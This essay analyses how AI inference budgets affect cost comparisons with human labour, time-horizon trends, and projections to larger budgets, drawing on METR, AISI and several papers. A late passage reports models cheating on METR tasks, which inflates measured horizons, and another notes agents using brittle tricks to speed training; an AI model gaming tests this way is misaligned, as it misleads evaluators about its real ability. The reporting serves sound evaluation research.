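|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $5 | $100 | 5% |
| Successor A | 4 hours | $20 | $400 | 5% |
| Successor B | 4 hours | $200 | $400 | 50% |

Both successors have four times their predecessor's horizon, and both cost more per task. The step to successor A could be repeated many times without making AI less competitive, but repeating the step to successor B just once would make AI five times as expensive as a person, because its cost as a share of a person's would rise tenfold again.

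Ord and Greenblatt measure nearly the same thing, since dividing Ord's hourly cost by the engineer's hourly rate of $120 gives Greenblatt's share, the AI's cost as a percentage of the engineer's. Ord's figures give shares from 0.3% for the cheapest models at their sweet spots to 290% for o3 at its full horizon (own arithmetic). Ord and Greenblatt disagree about whether the share is rising.

Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 resembled successor A, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the curves in his essay use made-up data. A reader commented on Redwood Research's essay that the pattern may not extend to ordinary engineering, where much of the work is finding out what the task is. An AI without that context may explore many wrong approaches, so its cost could rise faster than the length of the task.

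Measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute fit Greenblatt's view better than Ord's. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, found the fewest tokens that any tested agent had needed to solve each one, and compared this minimum with the time a skilled person would take. In both sets the relationship was a power law,

tokens needed ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with a between roughly 0.7 and 1.0.

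If a is 1.0, a task ten times longer takes ten times as many tokens, so tokens per human hour stay the same. If a is 0.7, the longer task takes only five times as many, and tokens per human hour fall by half (own arithmetic). In both cases, a longer task needs no more computing per human hour than a shorter one.

AISI's rule of thumb for agents suggests a steeper rise. Token use grows roughly a thousandfold from a one-minute task to a one-hour task, and again from a one-hour task to a one-week task, which would put the exponent a between 1.7 and 1.9 (own arithmetic, assuming a 40-hour week). The rule of thumb is probably very rough, but outsiders could not check because the paper behind the fitted range had not come out when AISI published it.

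The power law also only partly answers the question. It measures tokens, whose prices differ between models, includes only tasks that some agent solved, and combines models from different years. If only the newest models solve the longest tasks, and they use tokens more efficiently, the combined data will make long tasks appear to need fewer tokens than they would with any one model.

With the same models, a larger budget can still mean higher spending relative to human work. On AISI's cyber tests, raising the token limit 20-fold lengthened the leading models' time horizon only sevenfold, so the limit per human hour rose about 2.9-fold (own arithmetic). The tokens actually used may have risen by less.

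METR's records of individual runs provide the most direct test. In the later analysis, recent leading models' successful runs on tasks close to their 50% time horizon cost about 3% of what a person would have cost, and this share had not risen from one leading model to the next. When only successes that cost less than 1/32 of the human price were counted, the time horizon still doubled about every three months, almost as fast as with no cost limit.

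These results also have weaknesses. The analysis had to estimate costs from total token counts without knowing the split between input and output, and models may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. Including failed runs raised the costs of several reasoning models but did not produce an upward trend. The evidence from METR's tasks therefore favours Greenblatt, but it does not rule out a rising share in messier work or on benchmarks where developers set records with very large budgets.

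Epoch AI objects that Ord's data include only models that were state of the art at release, so even where he is right about a new capability, the data miss how quickly that capability gets cheaper. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a price of $350 an hour would drop to $120 in six to eight months (own arithmetic). That delay would keep growing only if each new leading model started at a higher multiple of the human price.

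### How much progress remains at a fixed budget

Ord had separately argued in October 2025 that most of the gains from reasoning models came from longer reasoning rather than from better answers at the same length. He compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was Anthropic's starting point.

For each benchmark, he drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different token counts and read off the score it would get with as few tokens as the older model used. The gap between that score and the older model's is the gain from training when both models use the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from using more tokens.

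| Benchmark | Gain at the same token count (points) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The percentages do not mean that a buyer could have gotten most of the gain by spending more on the older model, because such long chains of thought became useful only through reinforcement learning. Ord's comparison also covers only one company's first move to reasoning models. He thought comparing successive generations of reasoning models was more important, but outsiders can't easily separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of everything else that changes between releases.

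McFadyen and colleagues did compare successive model generations and found gains in reach and reliability at equal token budgets, so higher token use cannot explain those gains. They also warn of the opposite error to the one Ord describes, which is that a small fixed budget can hide progress. AISI's steeper cyber trend at the larger budget suggests the same.

Equal token budgets still leave out differences in price. Gundlach and colleagues therefore estimated how fast scores rose with and without an adjustment for what each model cost to run. They fitted

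transformed score = α + β × time + γ × log(price of running the benchmark),

then left out the price term and compared the two values of β, the rate of progress. If β is much smaller when the price is included, much of the apparent progress went together with higher prices. They did this for the same best-value models as in their price estimates, and separately for the few models that had led on score. The table gives the change in β when the price is included (own arithmetic from their coefficients).

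| Benchmark | Best-value models | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | −48% (53 data points) | 0% (7) |
| SWE-bench Verified | −19% (13) | −23% (5) |
| AIME | −15% (42) | +32% (5) |

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond is associated with higher prices, and much less on the other two benchmarks. But adjusting for price makes no difference among the seven leading models on GPQA Diamond. Five to seven data points are too few to separate the effect of price from that of time, so the result for the leading models, which matter most to Ord's worry, is inconclusive.

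The larger sample doesn't show cause and effect either. Expensive models are often also larger and better trained, so the price term captures more than the length of their reasoning. But a simpler comparison by Gundlach and colleagues suggests the same conclusion. Among models under a low price limit, progress on GPQA Diamond was slower and levelled off, while progress on the other two benchmarks was similar at any budget.

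On AIME problems, Ord attributes 92% of the gain to extra tokens, whereas Gundlach and colleagues find that higher prices account for little of the progress. Ord's figure describes the moment when long reasoning first became available, while the price study covers 19 months, long enough for cheaper models to catch up. At one point during those months, a $0.10 run of the AIME benchmark scored about as well as a $1 run had three months earlier. Higher spending can therefore account for most of a new result when it first appears but little of the longer trend.

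### METR's expenditure horizon

A measure of progress can also include the budget. METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and human labour buy the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. A developer can't raise the horizon just by letting an agent spend more, because the comparison gives human labour the same budget.

METR applied the measure to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

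To find out what human progress costs, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors. They estimated that six of their records, which together brought a 9.8% improvement, had taken about 140 hours, or 14 hours per 1%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate from the code how long other contributions had taken, and corrected the results upwards because the model had underestimated the interviewees' hours. The combined estimate was about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, METR rounded this to $2,500 per 1%.

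If A(x) is the percentage improvement an agent achieves after spending x dollars, its expenditure horizon is the value of x at which

A(x) = x / 2,500.

METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve record 78, from March 2026. It then re-ran their solutions many times, because training times vary by chance and an agent that keeps its best result will seem to improve even when it doesn't. The re-runs showed no improvement from GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and GPT-5.5's was $2,300.

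Opus 4.8 had made the training about 1.3% faster after spending $3,300, and only about 1.5% faster by the end of its budget. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have made it 4% faster (own arithmetic). METR explains the difference by comparing the work to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the fruit it can reach and then finds little more. People are slower but can reach higher, so they keep making progress at large budgets.

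GPT-5 made no progress at any budget up to $10,000, but models released within the next nine months did. Higher spending, which was Ord's worry, can't explain that difference. The gains were small, though. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 worth of labour into the contest and concludes that agents working alone had so far contributed little to the contest's progress.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

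| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing that assumption tenfold changes the result for Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120 (own arithmetic). The highest value exceeds the $10,000 limit on each run, so using it means assuming that the agent would have found nothing more with the extra money.

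Other choices push the estimates in different directions. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the agents' costs in most runs, and METR thinks its set-up was wasteful. METR left computing out of the human cost because the two contributors had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on it across all their records. But the contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. Some of the rest relied on brittle tricks, such as stopping the training as soon as it reached the target. METR also tested agents only on their own, although a person working with an agent may do better than either alone.

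The expenditure horizon is undefined when an agent is better value than a person at every budget, because the two curves never cross. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and run research experiments, may already contain such cases. On four tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than human experts for less money, counting computing costs for the model and an average salary of $119 an hour for the experts, so its expenditure horizon on those tasks is undefined within the budgets tested. The human results varied a great deal, and the tasks are not directly comparable with NanoGPT, where METR's agents began with a program that contributors had already made about 30 times faster. Still, METR's figures from July 2026 are probably too low for later models.

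### The budgets behind trends and forecasts

METR does not attach a dollar figure to its time-horizon trend. Its page of latest estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that agents work up to a token and time limit and that staff check whether the token budget was large enough. The page doesn't give the limits or the amount spent. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) quotes its original 2025 study, which used "sufficiently high token limits to reach a plateau in success rate".

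According to the note, this roughly amounts to reporting the score at the highest reasonable level of spending. The rule works only if scores plateau. If they keep rising, the result depends on where the tester stops. In its paper on expenditure horizons, METR acknowledges that the time-horizon method does not fully specify a budget. It considers this a minor problem if agents stop improving at a cost well below that of human labour, but a serious one if they are still improving when they cost as much as a person.

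Anyone who extends METR's trend into the future also assumes this open budget unless they set one of their own. This applies both to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and to an individual buyer. Surveys like those run by the Forecasting Research Institute have a similar problem. If a question asks when AI will be able to do a job but doesn't give a price, one expert may give the date of the first success at any cost, and another the date when AI becomes cheaper than a person.

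On AISI's cyber tasks, the larger token budget had the same effect as about 13 months of progress (own arithmetic). Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore give dates more than a year apart if they assume different token budgets.

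## How uncertain are projections to larger budgets and later dates?

Noam Brown says in his lecture slides that a typical safety evaluation, which tests whether a model could contribute to catastrophic harm, has a budget of less than $100. A state could easily spend $10 million on run-time compute, at least 100,000 times as much (own arithmetic). He therefore argues that evaluators should project their results to larger budgets. In his 2026 talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Brown also proposed updating preparedness frameworks, developers' rules for which capabilities require which safeguards, to allow for realistic use of large budgets.

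Testing directly at large budgets is expensive. The cost limit on The Last Ones implies a price of $80 per 100 million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $4,000 with 10 million tokens per attempt and $400,000 with a billion (own arithmetic). Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that computing costs are squeezing safety testers, and that some get far less time with a model than they used to.

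Spending more can't always shorten a test either. Brown notes that if a model works for months on one job, the only way to know for sure how it behaves after a month is to run it for a month. GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4, so a month-long test would have taken more than half the time between the two releases (own arithmetic).

### How the assumed curve decides the answer

Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks with 1 million tokens per task and 40% with 10 million. The table extends these invented scores in three ways (own arithmetic).

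| Assumed curve | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line on a logarithmic axis | 50% | 60% |
| Unsolved share shrinks by a seventh with each tenfold step | 49% | 56% |
| Gap to a 45% ceiling shrinks by two thirds with each tenfold step | 43% | 44% |

All three curves pass through both measured scores, but they diverge more the further they are extended beyond them. Over five tenfold increases in budget, such as from $100 to $10 million, the straight line rises from 40% to 90%, while the curve with a ceiling stays below 45%.

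Chance adds a second error. If the two scores come from one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the straight-line projection of 60% has a 95% margin of about 18 points either way. With 1,000 tasks, the margin shrinks to 6 points (own arithmetic). Using more tasks makes the projection more precise, but it can't show that a straight line is the right curve.

A curve that is still rising at the largest tested budget may also be close to its ceiling. The invented curve with a ceiling is rising by 6.5 points per tenfold increase in budget at 10 million tokens, and by 2.2 points at 100 million (own arithmetic). Both rates are above McFadyen and colleagues' one-point threshold for a plateau, so the curve would count as still rising at both budgets. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 may be similar cases on SWE-Bench Pro. Both count as still improving at 30 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues judge from the graph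 that the two models' curves probably flatten soon after.

Evidence from agents suggests that straight-line projections eventually run too high. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and rated their solutions with Elo, the chess rating system. The agents kept finding better solutions throughout the range, but the gain per tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then declined. Independent attempts gain exactly 400 points per tenfold increase, because the best of ten times as many attempts beats the best of the smaller set ten times out of eleven, which Elo scores as a 400-point lead (own arithmetic). Once an agent's gain falls below that, starting fresh sessions is a better use of tokens than continuing the old one. Elo doesn't measure how much better one solution is than another, so the slowdown in a percentage score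 could be larger or smaller.

Projections can also be too low if they assume that newer models will plateau where older ones did. In cybersecurity tests with the company Irregular, AISI found that extra budget had until recently added mostly cost, because many models soon plateaued. From November 2025, new models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and solved some tasks for the first time.

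Even the direction of the effect can depend on the set-up. In a case study in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents had to estimate redshift, the stretching of light from distant objects. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. The average changed as follows when the budget rose from short to long:

- With no extra information, it fell from −0.43 to −0.71, which fits an agent pursuing a wrong approach further.
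- With a description of the interface, it rose from −0.61 to −0.38.
- With the full protocol, it did not change, because every run already matched the reference result.

A projection from any one of these set-ups would have failed for the other two.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Independent attempts at the same task should be the easiest case to project, because the mathematics is known. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested such projections on existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem. The problems covered mathematics, programming and getting harmful answers out of a model. From an average of one to 100 attempts per problem, they predicted how many problems a model would solve within as many as 1,000 attempts.

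The most common method fits a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and it often predicted that models would solve more than 100% of the problems. The method of Schaeffer and colleagues, when extended to make such predictions, consistently underestimated results for large numbers of attempts.

Straight-line projections fail partly because easy problems dominate the early part of the curve and hard ones dominate the later part. Suppose the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. It falls from 100% after one attempt to 17% after ten. A straight line through those two points on log-log axes predicts that 0.5% of problems remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the formula gives 5% (own arithmetic, with invented figures).

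Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each problem. They also use more of the attempts on the problems with the fewest successes. Whether a model solves a problem 25% or 75% of the time hardly matters for a forecast of 1,000 attempts, since the model will almost certainly solve it at least once either way. For some models, the average squared error was less than a tenth of that of the older methods, so the typical error was less than a third of theirs (own arithmetic).

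In a simulation with four attempts at each of 64 problems, the beta fit had a typical error of 0.4 percentage points at 1,000 attempts, compared with 17 points for the older distribution method (own arithmetic from the squared errors). But the simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution, so the beta fit's main assumption held exactly. The fit also requires independent attempts with a fixed chance of success. It therefore doesn't apply to agents that learn from their errors as they work, and most large budgets are now spent on such agents.

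Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that if a tester makes n attempts at each task, the results generally can't determine the success rate for more than n attempts. Adding tasks or changing the statistical method doesn't remove this limit.

For example, suppose success rates in one benchmark are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while in another, half of the tasks have a success rate of 21.1% and the other half 78.9%. In both benchmarks, three attempts per task would leave a quarter of the tasks with no successes, a quarter with one, a quarter with two and a quarter with three. After 20 attempts, 4.8% of the tasks in the first benchmark would remain unsolved, but only 0.4% in the second (own arithmetic). Telling the benchmarks apart requires more than three attempts per task, however many tasks are tested.

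To measure the effect on real data, Singh and Singh used a dataset from Bradley Brown and colleagues with 10,000 attempts per problem. They calculated which shares of problems could remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, given the results of only 16 or 64 attempts per problem. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and CodeContests contains programming problems.

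| Benchmark and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Possible range from 16 attempts | Possible range from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71% | 50–78% | 71% |

With 16 attempts, the top of the range for the larger model on MATH is more than 2,600 times the bottom. Using 64 attempts nearly removes the ambiguity in all four cases, although Singh and Singh chose these cases as illustrations and do not claim they are typical. The ranges also assume an unlimited supply of similar tasks. For a real test with 128 tasks and 16 attempts each, a deliberately cautious method gives a 95% interval for the first row of practically zero to 42%.

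They also checked the beta method against the full records, without assuming that zero successes in 10,000 attempts meant a success rate of zero. With 64 attempts per problem, the method predicted that 0.001% of GSM8K problems would remain unsolved, but the estimate from the records was about 0.2%. Almost all of that 0.2% came from one problem, which the model had solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. On the other three rows, the predicted unsolved share was 6% to 43% too high.

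### Minimum informative budgets

The theory is less developed for agents that work through one long attempt. AISI is working on methods for predicting performance at high budgets from runs at lower ones, but lists whether this is possible as an open question. It also wants to set minimum informative budgets, which it looks for by testing whether the model still solves new tasks when given more tokens. A low score at such a budget would suggest that the model lacks the ability, whereas a model with a smaller budget might only have run out of tokens.

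The check can fail when tasks are long. On The Last Ones, a tester who compared 1 million with 10 million tokens would have found no successes at either budget and might have concluded that reach had stopped rising. Task length can help a tester judge whether the budget was large enough. AISI's estimate of how token needs grow with human working time implies that a 20-hour task needs 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task (own arithmetic). If the budget does not cover that increase, a flat curve is weak evidence about the longer task.

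A few expensive runs can also test a projection, especially on tasks that the model failed at lower budgets. In the invented example, the model fails 60 of 100 tasks at 10 million tokens. With a billion tokens, it would solve a third of those 60 if the straight line is right, and about 7% if the curve with a 45% ceiling is right. A tester could pick 20 of the 60 at random and run each once with a billion tokens, for about $16,000 instead of $400,000. Four or more successes would favour the straight line. This rule would pick the wrong curve about 6% of the time, whichever was true (own arithmetic). The method would not help with a budget of $10 million for one task, because most testers can't afford even a single run.

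### Errors in months and dates

Converting a larger budget into months of progress adds further errors. Let m be the multiple of the budget, D the time in which the horizon doubles at a fixed budget, and e an exponent such that the horizon grows in proportion to the budget to the power e. Then

months = e × log₂(m) × D.

On AISI's cyber tasks, e is about 0.60 to 0.65, because 20 times more tokens lengthened horizons six- to sevenfold. The table combines these values of e with the doubling times at AISI's large and small budgets to show what a 1,000-fold budget would be worth if gains continue at the same rate (own arithmetic).

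| Doubling time | e = 0.60 | e = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | 17 months | 19 months |
| 4.7 months | 28 months | 30 months |

Most of the spread comes from the doubling time. The slower trend applies to a buyer deciding whether to wait, and it gives 28 to 30 months.

That range is much too narrow. AISI describes the frontier horizons as roughly 2 and 14 hours. If the true values lie between 1.5 and 2.5 hours and between 12 and 16 hours, e could be from 0.52 to 0.79, and the estimate widens to 25 to 37 months. The formula also extrapolates a relationship measured over a 20-fold budget range to a 1,000-fold one. If gains stopped at the edge of the tested range, the 1,000-fold budget would be worth no more than the 20-fold one, or 12 to 13 months (own arithmetic).

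Projections to later dates have the same weakness, because an error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead they go. Starting from a 14-hour horizon, models would reach 160 hours, about a month of human work, in 10 months on the fast trend and 17 on the slow one. They would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of work, in 21 or 34 months (own arithmetic). The data don't guarantee that either trend will last that long.

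The projected date also depends on how fast prices fall. A result that costs $10 million today would cost $100 in four and a half years if prices fall 13-fold a year, and in just over seven years if they fall fivefold. At the 10,000-fold yearly drop that Brown suggested as a possibility, it would take 15 months (own arithmetic).

### Faulty tests, prices, small samples and cheating

Faults in a benchmark can change the shape of the curve of score against budget. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of the tasks, a perfect model's score will level off at 95%, and a tester may mistake this for the model's limit. Tests that accept wrong answers can make the score rise with the budget even when the model's ability doesn't. If a test passes 1% of wrong answers, a model that can't solve a task has a 63% chance of passing it at least once in 100 attempts (own arithmetic).

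Benchmarks also change between studies. McFadyen and colleagues used at most 100 tasks from each of their main benchmarks and left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They warn that their scores are therefore not directly comparable with published ones, so combining the two in a single curve would be misleading. Singh and Singh point out that a success rate depends on the whole set-up, including the prompt, the limits and the program that reads the answers.

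List prices include a profit margin that outsiders don't know. If every price is twice the true cost, the curve shifts sideways by 0.3 of a tenfold step, which changes the score by only three points on a line that gains ten points per step (own arithmetic). A margin that changes over time distorts projections more, because price cuts in a price war look like technical progress. Dollar projections are least reliable for the state in Brown's example, which might run models on its own chips and never pay a list price.

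Trends across model generations often rest on very few models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gain less from splitting a budget into parallel attempts, but the trends on all five benchmarks come from the same six models, so they don't independently confirm one another. The strongest trend, on TerminalBench, has a rank correlation of −0.73 between release date and gain, where −1 would mean that every newer model gained less than the one before. Six models in random order would show a trend at least this strong, in either direction, 5.6% of the time (own arithmetic).

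Cheating can create more uncertainty than all of these errors. METR's 50% time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of tasks is 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores the attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is almost 25 times the lowest. If horizons double every three months, as in METR's records of individual runs, that gap equals nearly 14 months of progress (own arithmetic). Larger budgets may make the problem worse, since a longer attempt gives a model more opportunities to cheat.

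### What to measure and what to report

Which errors a tester can reduce depends on what kind of data the tester adds.

| Source of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Chance in the selection of tasks | More tasks |
| Success beyond the tested number of attempts | More attempts per task |
| Shape of the curve beyond the tested budget | Runs at larger budgets |
| Few models in a trend | New releases, or tests of more existing models |
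| Wrong answer keys and weak tests | Checking the tasks by hand |
| Unknown profit margins | Cost data from developers |
| Cheating | Tests that are harder to exploit, and a stated scoring rule |

Adding more tasks, the usual remedy for an uncertain score, fixes only the first of these problems. A new model release extends the trend but can also make the old capability curves obsolete, as happened in AISI's cyber tests.

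Singh and Singh want testers to distinguish between what they measured directly, the full range of values compatible with those measurements, and forecasts that depend on an assumed model. A forecast should come with a check against data that the tester held back when fitting it. For a projection to a larger budget, the tester could fit the curve without the highest tested budget and then predict the score there. McFadyen and colleagues add that testers should report the rules of the test, such as how often a model may submit an answer and what feedback it gets, and should compare models at equal budgets over a wide range.

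A projection in dollars needs the date and source of its prices, and a projection in months needs the doubling time and the budget at which it was measured. Anyone projecting an agent's results should also report how many attempts involved cheating and the result under each way of scoring those attempts.

A well-stated projection for the invented model might read as follows. On 100 tasks with one attempt each, the model solved 30% with 1 million tokens and 40% with 10 million. No cheating was found, and no larger budget was tested. At 1 billion tokens, a straight line gives 60%, with a sampling error of 18 points either way, and a curve with a 45% ceiling gives 44%. Both fit the measurements equally well.
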